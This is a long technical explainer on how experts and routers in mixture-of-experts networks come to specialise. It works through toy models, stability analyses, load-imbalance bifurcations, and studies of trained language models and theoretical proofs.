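Here $p_i$ is the prior, the probability of choosing expert $i$ before the answer is known, and $h_i$ is the posterior, the probability that expert $i$ was the source once the answer is known. The router moves $p_i$ towards $h_i$ and stops when they agree. The expert's update is $h_i(d - E_i)$. Jacobs (2008) points out in a later teaching note, *Mixtures-of-Experts*, that typically only one expert has a large posterior on a given training example, so only that expert learns it.

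The posterior matters most early in training. Suppose two experts have equal routing weights and lie at distances 2 and 3 from the target. Under the expected-error objective, ignoring a common factor of 2, their updates are 1.0 and 1.5, so the worse expert moves faster. Under the likelihood objective, their posteriors are about 0.92 and 0.08, and their updates are 1.85 and 0.23. The expert that already fits better adapts faster, which increases the difference.

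Applied to the two-input example, the likelihood objective gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \tfrac12\Big[\tanh\Big(\frac{u}{2} + c\Big) - c\Big], \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \sigma(u + 2c) - \sigma(u)$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For small $c$ and $u$ these reduce to $u/4$ and $c/2$, exactly as before. The two objectives break the symmetry at the same speed and assign the inputs by the same rule.

Later, $u$ keeps growing without stopping, because $\sigma(u+2c)$ is always larger than $\sigma(u)$ when $c$ is positive. The routing weight of expert 1 on the input $+1$ tends to one, and $c$ tends to $\tanh(\infty) = 1$, so each expert ends up correct on its own input. The routing sharpens slowly at the end, since the weight left on the wrong expert falls roughly as $1.2/t$ and is still about 1% after 100 time units.

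| Objective | Growth rate near the symmetric state | Expert outputs at the end | Routing weights at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error of the blend | 0.354 | ±1.414 | 85% and 15% |
| Half the expected error of one chosen expert | 0.183 | ±1 | Tend to 100% and 0% |
| Likelihood, as in the 1991 paper | 0.354 | ±1 | Tend to 100% and 0% |

The difference between the experts grows more slowly under the expected-error objective because that objective also pulls each expert towards the average of all the targets, which is zero here, and this pull opposes their separation.

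### The vowel experts separating

The vowel experiment shows the same sequence in a small but real task. Jacobs and colleagues trained on the first 50 of their 75 speakers, tested on the other 25 and repeated each simulation 25 times. They stopped each run when the average squared error on the training set reached 0.08.

| Network | Average passes over the data | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
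| 4 experts | 1,124 | 23 |
| 8 experts | 1,083 | 12 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 2,209 | 83 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 2,435 | 124 |

All four were equally accurate, so the benefit was faster training. Doubling the number of experts shortened training slightly, while doubling the ordinary network's hidden units lengthened it.

Jacobs and colleagues also plotted the line that each expert drew between vowels after every pass. The router began by giving all the experts equal weight on every case, so every expert received errors from all four vowels, and all the lines moved towards the best single line for the whole data set. Then one or more experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels, and the lines moved apart.

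In the illustrated run, which had eight experts, expert 5 specialised in the vowel pair in "heed" and "hid", while experts 4 and 6 both specialised in the other pair. The decision lines of experts 4 and 6 moved together to the best single line for that pair, then separated to fit a slight curve in the boundary. Symmetry therefore broke twice, first between the vowel pairs and later between the two experts on the same pair.

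Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, repeated the exercise with ten vowels and larger experts. They set the weights in the router's last layer to zero and drew all other weights at random between −0.5 and 0.5 "to break symmetry". This corresponds to starting the two-input example with $u = 0$ and a nonzero $c$. They described a loop in which gradient descent raises the weight the router gives to experts that do better than average on a case, and improves each expert on the cases where its weight is high. After training, the router nearly always gave one expert a weight close to one.

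With only the two resonant frequencies as input, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of recordings from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for a single network. One expert always handled the four front vowels. This supports the idea that competing experts find useful groupings, but neither paper trained the same mixture on the blend error for comparison, so these experiments don't test the mathematical argument that blending leads to shared work.

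### What changes when only k experts run

Language models train on a blend of the experts' outputs. The 1991 objective needs a target to compare each expert with, and a layer in the middle of a Transformer has no target of its own, only a gradient from the layers above. But top-k routing limits how much experts can compensate for one another, because only the selected experts contribute to the blend.

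Top-1 routing also makes the experts separate faster. In the two-input example with softmax applied before selection, if $u$ is positive but tiny, expert 1 runs only on the input $+1$, with a weight of about one half. Its output starts to grow at the rate $1/4$ however small $u$ is, and passes 1 after about 5.4 time units. The slow exponential phase disappears because selection gives the two experts entirely different data from the start. Any nonzero $u$ divides the inputs usefully in this toy problem, but a random router in a real network may not.

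Selection also limits what the router can learn from. When softmax follows selection, the earlier formula still holds, but $y$ contains only the $k$ selected experts. The update compares those experts only with each other, so the gradient doesn't reflect whether an unselected expert would have done better. An early assignment may therefore persist because training never tries the alternative.

### A shared direction for router and expert

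Ahrac and colleagues propose a more specific account of how a router row and its expert come to match in such layers. They consider the experts used in most recent language models. Each hidden neuron $k$ of an expert has two sets of input weights, gate weights $w_k$ and up weights $v_k$. The neuron computes the dot products $w_k \cdot x$ and $v_k \cdot x$ with the hidden state $x$, passes the first through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the second. A final matrix combines the neurons' outputs into the expert's output.

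Because $v_k$ acts only through the product $v_k \cdot x$, the chain rule makes its gradient a single number times $x$. The same holds for $w_k$, and for the router row $r_i$, whose score is $r_i \cdot x$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \delta_k \, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i \, x$$

The number $\delta_k$ contains the routing weight, the error signal backpropagated through the final matrix, and the neuron's gate value. For the router, the full softmax derivative gives $\gamma_i = p_i \, g\cdot(E_i - y)$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Ahrac and colleagues write out only the part that comes from the expert's own routing weight, but the part they omit is also a multiple of $x$, so the conclusion still holds.

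After many such steps, $r_i$ and the input weights of expert $i$ each equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of hidden states. If softmax is applied after selection, only tokens routed to expert $i$ contribute to either sum. The router row and the expert therefore learn from the same tokens, so a new token similar to those should receive a high router score and also activate the expert's neurons.

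Each expert and its router row accumulate a distinct set of hidden states only because the router selects some experts and not others for each token. Any two linear maps that read the same vector have gradients along that vector, so under soft routing all the experts and router rows would accumulate the same hidden states with different coefficients. Even with selection, unselected router rows receive some gradient if softmax comes before selection, and an auxiliary load-balancing loss adds a gradient to every row on every token.

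Training on the same tokens doesn't force the router row and the expert's weights to align, either. Suppose an expert has received two tokens whose hidden states are equal in length and at right angles. If the router row adds both hidden states and a neuron adds one and subtracts the other, the two results are also at right angles. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the argument when training uses AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately and so changes the direction of the update. They treat alignment as a prediction to test.

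### Testing the match in trained models

Ahrac and colleagues began with OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models) and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They ran each model on the titles of 1,000 English Wikipedia articles. For the last token of each title, they recorded the router score of every selected expert and the overall size of its gate and up dot products. In all three models, higher scores went with larger dot products, even though the experts do not use the score to compute them.

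Comparing selected and unselected experts on the same token gave less uniform results. The differences below are in standard deviations, averaged over layers. Positive values mean the selected experts responded more strongly.

| Model | Gate difference | Layers with a positive gate difference | Up difference | Layers with a positive up difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
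| Qwen3 | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE fits the prediction throughout. In each of the other two models, one set of weights shows the effect and the other barely does, and the derivation does not explain why they differ.

The timing fits better. Ahrac and colleagues followed a model with about one billion weights from its random start through 94 billion tokens. The correlation between router score and gate activity rose early, as the loop would suggest, and then partly declined. After the start, it stayed higher for routed pairs than for unrouted ones, and higher than when they shuffled the router rows among the experts. The shuffled comparison is the strongest evidence because it rules out a general tendency for all scores and activations to rise together.

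They also tested whether experts use the direction their router row picks out. Working on one OLMoE layer at a time, they left the choice of experts and the routing weights unchanged, but removed the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions, taken from the same expert's weights and at right angles to the router row. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction. In layer 13, removing the router direction slightly lowered the loss.

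The router direction ranked first of 33 in importance only in layer 14. It ranked between second and fifth in thirteen layers, eleventh in layer 1 and last in layer 13. The comparison may also favour the router direction. The router selects an expert because the token has a large component along that expert's row, so removing this component probably removes more of the input than removing a typical orthogonal direction.

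The most informative test replaced the trained router altogether. If a router row is mainly a summary of the tokens its expert has received, an explicit summary should do almost as well. Ahrac and colleagues gave each expert a running average $m_i$ of its hidden states, updated at every step by

$$m_i \leftarrow 0.99\, m_i + 0.01\, \bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean hidden state of the tokens just routed to expert $i$. Each token went to the six experts, out of 64, whose averages pointed most nearly in its direction, after a small adjustment to keep expert use even. This router has no trainable weights and receives no gradient.

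After 50 billion tokens, the model's perplexity on its training data was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for an otherwise similar model with a trained router. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) On held-out web text, the figures were 21.01 and 20.40. The extra loss came mainly from rare words and tokens near the boundary between experts, where an average is unreliable.

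The running-average router has no information about which expert does better on a token, so gradient descent does not produce the router's half of the loop described at the start. It is replaced by a simpler loop in which an expert that receives certain tokens attracts similar ones and trains on them. The small loss in quality suggests that this clustering accounts for much of what the trained router contributes in that model. Some of the error signal may still affect the assignment indirectly, because the layers below continue to train and can change the hidden states that the router groups.

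It is hard to say how much a 2.6% rise in perplexity matters, because the experiment covers only one model size and the four routing methods it compares do not include a fixed random assignment. That baseline would show how much worse the model performs without meaningful routing.

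## When the undifferentiated state is stable and when it is not

In the two-input example, almost any small difference between the experts grew, but nothing there opposed the growth. Real training has forces that shrink these differences as well as forces that enlarge them. If the shrinking forces are stronger near the symmetric state, small differences die out and the experts become alike again.

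### Saddle points and linear stability

In the symmetric state of the two-input example, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so training that starts exactly there stays there. Such a stationary point can be a minimum, where every move raises the loss. It can also be a saddle point, where some moves raise the loss and others lower it, as at the top of a mountain pass. For small $c$ and $u$, the loss is approximately

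$$L \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,cu$$

The loss is 0.495 with $c = u = 0.1$ and 0.505 with $c = 0.1$ and $u = -0.1$, so the symmetric state is a saddle point. The loss falls when the router favours each expert on the input that the expert already answers better.

A linear stability test determines whether very small displacements from a stationary point grow or shrink. It keeps only the terms proportional to the displacement and finds the combinations that grow or shrink at a constant rate. A single growing combination, such as the one with rate 0.354 in the example, makes the state unstable, because a random start nearly always contains some of it. In a larger network, the experts may still be improving together while they are alike, and the same test then applies only to the differences between them. The test covers only small displacements, so it can't show where training ends up or rule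 out other stable states further away.

A strict saddle is a stationary point where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Rastegar proves that, when routing is sharp enough, every stationary point with the wrong division of inputs is a strict saddle. But the theorem assumes that the corresponding problem with all-or-nothing routing already has this downward curvature, so it doesn't explain where the curvature comes from.

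### Weight decay and assumed noise can hold experts together

Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Adding decay at the rate $\lambda$ to both numbers in the two-input example gives, near the symmetric state,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{u}{4} - \lambda c, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \frac{c}{2} - \lambda u$$

Decay lowers the growth rate from 0.354 to $0.354 - \lambda$, so every small difference shrinks if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.354. The full equations then have no other resting point, so large differences disappear too. The table shows where training settles for weaker decay.

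| Weight decay | Expert outputs | Weight of expert 1 on input +1 | Blend on input +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.41 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | ±1.08 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | ±0.75 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | ±0.40 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Above 0.354 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

This change is a pitchfork bifurcation. Above the threshold decay rate, the undifferentiated state is the only stable state. Below the threshold, it is unstable, and there are two stable states that are identical except that the experts' roles are swapped. A plot of the resting points against the decay rate looks like a three-pronged fork. The outer prongs separate gradually from the middle one, so decay just below the threshold produces only weakly specialised experts.

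Decay on only one of the two numbers can't stop the separation, because the symmetric state is stable only if the product of the expert and router decay rates exceeds 1/8. The threshold of 0.354 for equal rates is specific to this task and can't be compared directly with the decay settings of a language model, whose loss has different slopes. Decay strong enough to keep these two experts alike also stops them from learning anything, since their blended output stays at zero.

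The likelihood objective of 1991 contains a less obvious restraint. It treats each expert's answer as correct up to random error with a variance of one. Let this assumed variance be $s^2$ instead, and freeze the router so that each expert always has a routing weight of one half. With experts at $c$ and $-c$, the update becomes

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{1}{2s^2}\Big[\tanh\Big(\frac{c}{s^2}\Big) - c\Big]$$

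For small $c$ the bracket is about $c\,(1/s^2 - 1)$, which is positive only if $s^2$ is below 1, the variance of the targets $+1$ and $-1$. If the objective allows for errors with a larger variance, both experts remain plausible sources of every answer, so their posteriors stay close to one half and each expert moves towards the average of all the targets. With $s^2 = 0.8$ the experts settle at about ±0.71, with $s^2 = 0.5$ at about ±0.96, and with $s^2 = 1.2$ they return to zero.

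Letting the router learn removes this threshold. In this task, the correct target can be inferred from the input, so the router can sort the inputs even when the posteriors alone would not separate the experts. The growth rate falls from 0.354 at an assumed variance of 1 to 0.125 at a variance of 2, so a large assumed variance delays specialisation but does not prevent it.

### Kiselev's model of uneven expert use

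The same kind of threshold appears in a model of how often the router uses each expert. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, gives each of two experts a single score $z_i$ that doesn't depend on the input. At each step the router picks one expert at random, with softmax probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and then updates both scores:

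$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,(a\,s_i - \gamma z_i + b_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for the expert just picked and 0 for the other. The reinforcement $a$ raises the picked expert's score, the forgetting rate $\gamma$ pulls every score back towards zero, and $b_i$ is a constant external bias, for example from skewed data. The softmax divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the expert with the higher score more likely to be picked.

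When the steps are small, the random picks average out, and the difference between the scores, $y = z_1 - z_2$, follows a single equation:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h, \qquad h = b_1 - b_2$$

The hyperbolic tangent equals $p_1 - p_2$, the difference between the two experts' shares of the inputs. With no outside push ($h = 0$), a small $y$ grows at the rate $a/2T - \gamma$. Using both experts equally is therefore stable if $a < 2\gamma T$ and unstable if $a > 2\gamma T$. Kiselev proves that a pitchfork bifurcation separates the two cases.

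With $T = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold is $a = 0.2$. At $a = 0.3$, the resting points satisfy $y = 3\tanh(y/2)$. The solutions are zero, which is unstable, and about ±2.58. In either of the nonzero states, one expert receives about 93% of the inputs and the other about 7%. Which expert receives the larger share depends on the initial scores and the early random picks.

A winning expert then tends to stay ahead even if the outside push turns against it. Suppose expert 1 is ahead and $h$ falls slowly below zero. Expert 1's share declines from 93% to about 79% as $h$ approaches −0.042, where the state disappears and the system jumps to one in which expert 1 has about 4%. Raising $h$ back to zero doesn't reverse the jump, because expert 1 recovers its lead only when $h$ reaches +0.042. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The half-width of the hysteresis loop, 0.042 here,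 is the largest opposing push that the winning expert can withstand, and it increases with the reinforcement.

For $N$ experts, the threshold is $a = N\gamma T$. With the same forgetting rate and temperature, it is 0.2 for two experts, 0.8 for eight and 38.4 for 384. The threshold rises with $N$ because, when the experts are used almost equally, a small lead in score increases an expert's share by only about $1/(NT)$ times that lead.

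A layer with more experts can still settle into uneven use below its higher threshold. Kiselev warns that the linear test is no substitute for a full analysis of many experts, and solving the equations for eight experts shows why. At $a = 0.5$, which is below the threshold of 0.8, even use is stable, so a small disturbance would fade. But there is another stable state in which one expert receives about 94% of the inputs, so a large early advantage for one expert could become permanent. Such states exist from about $a = 0.43$ upwards.

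The model's main simplification is to reinforce an expert by the same amount $a$ whenever the router picks it, whether its answer was good or bad. This constant replaces the whole feedback loop between router and expert, and unlike the gradient, it doesn't shrink as the error shrinks. Kiselev doesn't measure $a$ or $\gamma$ in a language model, so the formula can't yet predict whether a particular model will use its experts unevenly.

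### Simulations and small trained models

Kiselev first simulated the random rule itself, using batches of inputs. With $a = 3$, imbalance appeared at lower temperatures than the formula predicts, probably because growth near the threshold is too slow to show up in a finite run. The measured threshold still changed with the forgetting rate roughly as predicted, and the hysteresis loop widened as the reinforcement increased. These runs test the averaging step, because they use the same rule as the equation.

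He then trained three small two-expert networks by gradient descent, adding an adjustable bias $h$ to each router's scores to favour one expert.

The first network had to learn a function with one straight piece for negative inputs and another for positive inputs, plus a slight ripple. Each expert could fit one straight line, and routing was soft. While the bias was small, the router learned a boundary near zero and used both experts. A large bias in either direction sent all the inputs to one expert, and the error rose because one line can't fit both pieces. When Kiselev swept the bias slowly up and then down, the two sweeps ended with the experts in opposite roles.

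With top-1 routing on the same problem, the router used one expert almost exclusively as the bias grew. A penalty for unequal routing weights made this change more gradual. At a fixed bias of 2, small penalties had almost no effect, but penalties above a certain strength brought the second expert back into use and reduced the error.

The third network classified small images of handwritten digits. Each expert had only four hidden neurons to process the 64 pixel values. The results are averages over five runs. Without the penalty, a stronger bias made expert use less even and lowered accuracy on new images. With the penalty, use stayed closer to even and accuracy did not fall in the same way. Kiselev notes that the narrow hidden layer is essential to this result, because an expert with enough neurons can solve the whole task by itself, and then uneven use hardly affects accuracy.

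All these experiments imposed the bias from outside, so they show that a router can fail to overcome a persistent preference for one expert. They don't test whether a tiny accidental lead grows into a large one, and the trained networks have no constant $a$ to compare with the threshold. Under top-1 selection, an expert that received no inputs could also be practically impossible to bring back, even in conditions where the smooth equation would predict recovery.

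### Uneven use is different from a division of labour

Kiselev's scores are the same for every input, so his model can break the symmetry in load (how much input each expert receives) but not in assignment (which inputs go to which expert). When expert 1 receives 93% of the inputs, it receives 93% of the computer code and 93% of the prose.

In the two-input example, by contrast, each expert receives exactly half of the total routing weight throughout training, but the router learns to send them different inputs. If that router also had a bias, the bias's gradient would stay at zero because the contributions from the two inputs cancel. The table compares several states for two equally common kinds of input, A and B.

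| State | Expert 1's weight on A | Expert 1's weight on B | Expert 1's load | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kiselev's uneven state | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Two-input example after training | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| The same router with a bias of 2 towards expert 1 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.4 |

Xu and colleagues point out that adding the same bias to an expert's score on every input can change the expert's load, but does not change the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two experts' routing weights) between groups of inputs. In the last row, the log-odds for A and B have gone from 1.76 and −1.76 to 3.76 and 0.24, which are still 3.52 apart. Under top-1 routing, however, both kinds of input would now go to expert 1, so the selection no longer reflects this difference.

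A change to a single router row acts as a bias if it lies along the component that all hidden states share, and it alters the assignment if it lies along a direction in which the tokens differ.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure assignment separately, using the average distance of each group's routing weights from the overall average, and the number of experts that rank first for at least one group. The last column of the table gives this distance for two experts and two equal groups. In a small Transformer with six experts, trained on news articles, the distance averaged 0.266 without load balancing and 0.241 with it. The spread between runs was about 0.06 in both cases, so balancing had no clear effect on how differently the router treated the groups. The number of first-ranked experts averaged 2.8 without balancing and 3.7 with it.

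### When a router first separates two kinds of input

Proposition 6.1 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition for the start of symmetry breaking in assignment. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, and group $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data, with hidden state $x_k$ and correct output $d_k$. One router serves all the groups, each score being a linear function of the hidden state plus a bias. At the starting moment it gives every group the same routing weights, which need not be equal across experts. All groups then receive the same blended output $y$, and the error on group $k$ is $e_k = d_k - y$. The proposition concerns how fast the routing weights $p^{(k)}$ and $p^{(\ell)}$ of two groups move apart under soft routing:

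$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(p^{(k)} - p^{(\ell)}\big) = B\,(x_k - x_\ell), \qquad B = \sum_m \pi_m\, M E\, e_m\, x_m^{\top}$$

The rows of $E$ are the experts' outputs. The matrix $M$ comes from the derivative of the softmax and removes whatever all experts share. The sum over groups $m$ measures how the errors vary with the hidden states, projected onto the differences between experts.

The right-hand side is zero in three cases. If all experts give the same output, $ME$ is zero. If the two groups have the same hidden state, the router cannot distinguish them. And if the errors are not suitably related to the hidden states, the pushes from different groups cancel or act in directions that don't distinguish the pair.

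In the two-input example, the experts output $c$ and $-c$, and each has its own router row. By the formula, the gap between expert 1's routing weights for the two inputs opens at the rate $c/2$. If both targets were +1, the two pushes would cancel and no gap would open at first. The experts would still differ and the router could still distinguish the inputs, but sending the inputs to different experts would bring no immediate benefit.

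Xu and colleagues checked the formula numerically in 64 random cases, and the typical prediction error was 0.002%. They also constructed 16 cases in which the right-hand side was zero, and in these the groups did not begin to separate.

The proposition describes only the first instant. Experts with a zero rate may still separate later if they change in a way that makes $B$ nonzero, and a positive rate doesn't guarantee a lasting division. The setting is also simplified. Each expert gives one output for all groups instead of computing a function of the input, and the hidden states are fixed, whereas in a language model the layers below keep changing them. In real top-k training, the router selects different experts for different tokens as soon as the tokens' scores differ, so the routing weights rarely start out equal across all inputs.

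### Whether the router moves in a useful direction

Two groups could separate along a boundary that has little to do with the task. Rastegar examined this in the Gaussian calculation that describes the router's half of the loop. A "teacher" produces the correct answers by applying a different linear rule on each side of a flat boundary. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and the rules differ by $d_* \cdot x$. The "student" being trained has two linear experts and a router with scores $u \cdot x$ and $-u \cdot x$, divided by a temperature $\tau$. Training starts with $u$ close to zero and the experts slightly different.

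The router's update near $u = 0$ then takes the form

$$u \leftarrow \Big(I + \frac{\eta}{\tau} M\Big)u, \qquad v^{\top} M v = \kappa\,(d_*^{\top}\Sigma v)\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, $\kappa$ is a positive number and $M$ is now a matrix that summarises how the errors respond to a small change in the router. If $v^\top M v$ is positive, at least one direction of $u$ grows exponentially, and that direction has some component along $v$. A router that was nearly balanced therefore begins to tilt towards the correct boundary. Growth per step is faster at lower temperatures.

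Two steps in Rastegar's argument need care. He takes $d_*^{\top}\Sigma v$ to be positive because the labels of the two sides can be swapped. But the swap reverses both $v$ and $d_*$, so the sign stays the same and the condition is a restriction on the task. He also assumes, rather than derives, how the errors respond to the router, and this assumption makes the push on the router zero at $u = 0$. The exact gradient, which he gives earlier in the same section, generally isn't zero there.

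Working with that exact gradient gives a simpler and stronger result in one natural case. Suppose the parts of the two rules that don't differ are linear, the student's experts average to the best single linear fit, and they differ by a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's difference, $\varepsilon\, d_* \cdot x$. The component along $v$ of the push on the router at $u = 0$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}\;\; d_*^{\top}\Sigma\, d_*$$

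This is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is, whatever the sign of $d_*^{\top}\Sigma v$. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the push points along $-v$, which gives the same boundary with the experts' roles exchanged. The router doesn't need an initial tilt to amplify, because the contrast between the experts pushes it directly, as $c$ pushes $u$ in the two-input example.

Rastegar also ran a numerical test in which the experts kept a small fixed difference and only the router trained. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel), the alignment of the router's direction with $v$ rose from 0.05 to 1.000 at all four temperatures tried, mostly within a few dozen steps. The test supports the conclusion that the router finds the useful boundary, but it doesn't distinguish exponential growth from a direct push. Because the experts never change, it also can't show whether joint training would preserve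 and enlarge the difference that the router relies on. Both the calculation and the test have only one correct boundary and no load balancing.

### How many examples specialisation needs

These calculations assume either unlimited data or a fixed set of inputs. In *Statistical Mechanics of the Mixture of Experts*, Kang and Oh (1996) asked how many training examples a mixture needs before specialised experts become the typical result. They also used a teacher and a student of the same design. Each has two experts that output +1 or −1 depending on which side of a plane the input lies, and a router that sends each input to exactly one expert. The teacher's router and expert vectors are all at right angles to one another.

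Kang and Oh used methods from statistical physics, rather than following gradient descent, to describe the student after very long training with random noise. By then, each setting of the weights occurs with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of errors. The strength of the noise is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to a router's temperature. The key quantity is $\alpha = P/N$, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, as both become very large.

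At a noise temperature of 5, the critical value is $\alpha = 51.5$, which would be about 5,150 examples for inputs with 100 dimensions. Below it, the student's router has no overlap with the teacher's, and each student expert resembles both teacher experts equally. Above it, the router's overlap rises steeply and each student expert begins to match one teacher expert. The error on new examples falls without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly at the critical value.

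The transition arises because specialised parameter settings make fewer errors but are far outnumbered by unspecialised ones. With few examples, the difference in errors is too small to outweigh the difference in numbers. This threshold is an amount of data, unlike the weight-decay threshold, which concerns the forces acting during training. Gradient descent could still fail to reach specialisation when there is enough data to favour it.

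In a tree of routers with four experts, Kang and Oh found two successive transitions as the number of examples grows. First, the top router divides the inputs into two halves, and the two experts within each half remain alike. With more examples, the lower routers begin to divide each half, and all four experts differ. The vowel experts also separated in two stages, but over training time rather than with more examples.

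The figure of 51.5 applies only to this setting. It depends on the noise level and comes from an approximation that is exact only when the noise is very strong. The student here can also reproduce the teacher perfectly, whereas ordinary text has no known set of exact rules for a language model's experts to match.

Kang and Oh saw the gradual transition as a distinctive advantage of mixtures of experts and concluded that local minima need not be a worry. Later work on *soft-committee machines*, related networks that add up the outputs of several hidden units without a router, suggests that the number of modules may explain why the transition was gradual. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) reports a gradual transition to specialised units when there are two of them, but a sudden one when there are more. Kang and Oh's tree of four experts divides in two at every stage, so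 it doesn't test a direct choice among several. In a sudden transition, the unspecialised state can remain stable against small disturbances even after a specialised state has become the better solution. Similarly, even use and heavily uneven use are both stable for eight experts in Kiselev's equations.

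## What has been proved about gradient descent finding specialists

The stability calculations show when a small difference between experts grows, but show little about where that growth leads. Three papers each prove that gradient training from random expert weights leads the experts to take on different parts of a problem while the router learns which inputs to send them. All three use artificial data simple enough to allow a proof, and some steps may depend on that simplicity.

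### A problem that one expert cannot solve

Chen and colleagues built a classification problem with $K$ hidden clusters. Each input is a collection of vectors called patches, in shuffled order, and the network must predict its label $y$, which is +1 or −1. An input from cluster $k$ contains the following patches.

| Patch | Content | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Label signal | $y\,\alpha\, v_k$ | The label, if the cluster is known |
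| Cluster signal | $\beta\, c_k$ | The cluster, but nothing about the label |
| Misleading signal | $\epsilon\,\gamma\, v_{k'}$ | Nothing, because the sign $\epsilon$ is random |
| All others | Gaussian noise | Nothing |

The vectors $v_k$ and $c_k$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. The strengths $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are random positive numbers. The misleading patch uses the label signal of some other cluster $k'$, so it looks just like a patch that would carry the label in that cluster.

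Each expert applies the same function $f$ to every patch and adds up the results. This sum prevents a single expert from solving the problem, as four inputs from clusters 1 and 2 show (without noise and with all strengths set to one).

| Input | Label and misleading patches | Cluster patch | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $+v_1,\ -v_2$ | $c_1$ | +1 |
| B | $+v_1,\ -v_2$ | $c_2$ | −1 |
| C | $-v_1,\ +v_2$ | $c_1$ | −1 |
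| D | $-v_1,\ +v_2$ | $c_2$ | +1 |

A and B differ only in the cluster patch, so classifying both correctly requires $f(c_1) > f(c_2)$. C and D require the opposite, so at least one of the four answers is wrong, whatever $f$ is. If the label and misleading signals have the same distribution of strengths, the half of the data in which their signs disagree splits into groups of four like this one. The error is then at least $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, which limits accuracy to 87.5%. Adding neurons or taking a fixed average of several experts doesn't help, because the result is still a sum over patches.

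A router removes the limit by using the cluster patch to choose which function is applied to the other patches. It can send A and C to an expert that responds only to $v_1$, and B and D to one that responds only to $v_2$. A single network with another layer could also combine information from different patches, so the theorem shows an advantage only over a single expert of this design.

### How the initial draw gives each expert a cluster

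Training begins with small random expert weights, router weights of zero and top-1 routing. At first, therefore, the noise between 0 and 1 added to each score at every step sends each input to a random expert, and all the experts train on the same mixture of clusters. They still separate because each neuron cubes its input, whereas experts that received the same mixture in the earlier two-input example would never have separated.

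Let $a_k = w \cdot v_k$ measure how well a neuron's weights $w$ match the label signal of cluster $k$. The derivative of $z^3$ is $3z^2$, so the average push on $a_k$ is proportional to $a_k^2$. Pushes towards the other patches nearly cancel, since the misleading signal has a random sign and the cluster signal occurs equally often with both labels. In suitable units of time,

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = a_k^2, \qquad a_k(t) = \frac{1}{1/a_k(0) - t}$$

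Suppose a neuron starts with a match of 0.05 to cluster 1 and 0.04 to cluster 2. After 18 time units, the matches are 0.50 and 0.14. If both matches start ten times smaller, at 0.005 and 0.004, the second has reached only 0.02 when the first reaches 0.50. Smaller starting weights therefore make the separation cleaner. The strongest initial match across all of an expert's neurons determines which cluster that expert learns first.

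Chen and colleagues call this the exploration stage. They prove that, by its end, each expert makes almost no errors on its own cluster but a substantial number on every other. They rescale each expert's gradient to a fixed length, so an expert that receives fewer inputs still trains at the same speed. Without the rescaling, an expert that received more inputs early on could also train faster, and the proof would have to account for uneven use of the experts.

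Every cluster also needs at least one expert whose initial weights favour it. Each expert is equally likely to favour any of the $K$ clusters, so the theorem requires somewhat more than $K \log K$ experts. With four clusters, random initialisation covers all of them about 9% of the time if there are four experts and 62% of the time if there are eight. Exceeding 99% takes 21 experts.

### How the router learns the cluster signals

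The router barely changes during exploration because its gradient is proportional to the experts' outputs. Those outputs are sums of cubes of small numbers, so they remain tiny until the experts have learned something.

Once an expert is accurate on cluster $k$, its output has the correct sign for inputs from that cluster, so giving it more router weight on those inputs lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore adds the inputs' patches to the expert's router row. The label signal enters this sum with a plus sign about as often as with a minus sign and largely cancels, while the cluster signal always enters with a plus sign and accumulates. The experts' own updates are also multiplied by the label, which makes the label signal accumulate and the cluster signal cancel. The router therefore learns the cluster signal, while the experts learn the label signal.

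The router can learn under top-1 routing because the algorithm applies softmax before selecting an expert. Random noise added to the router's scores keeps the choice of expert from changing abruptly when scores are close, and it stops affecting the choice once one expert's score is at least one point higher than every other's.

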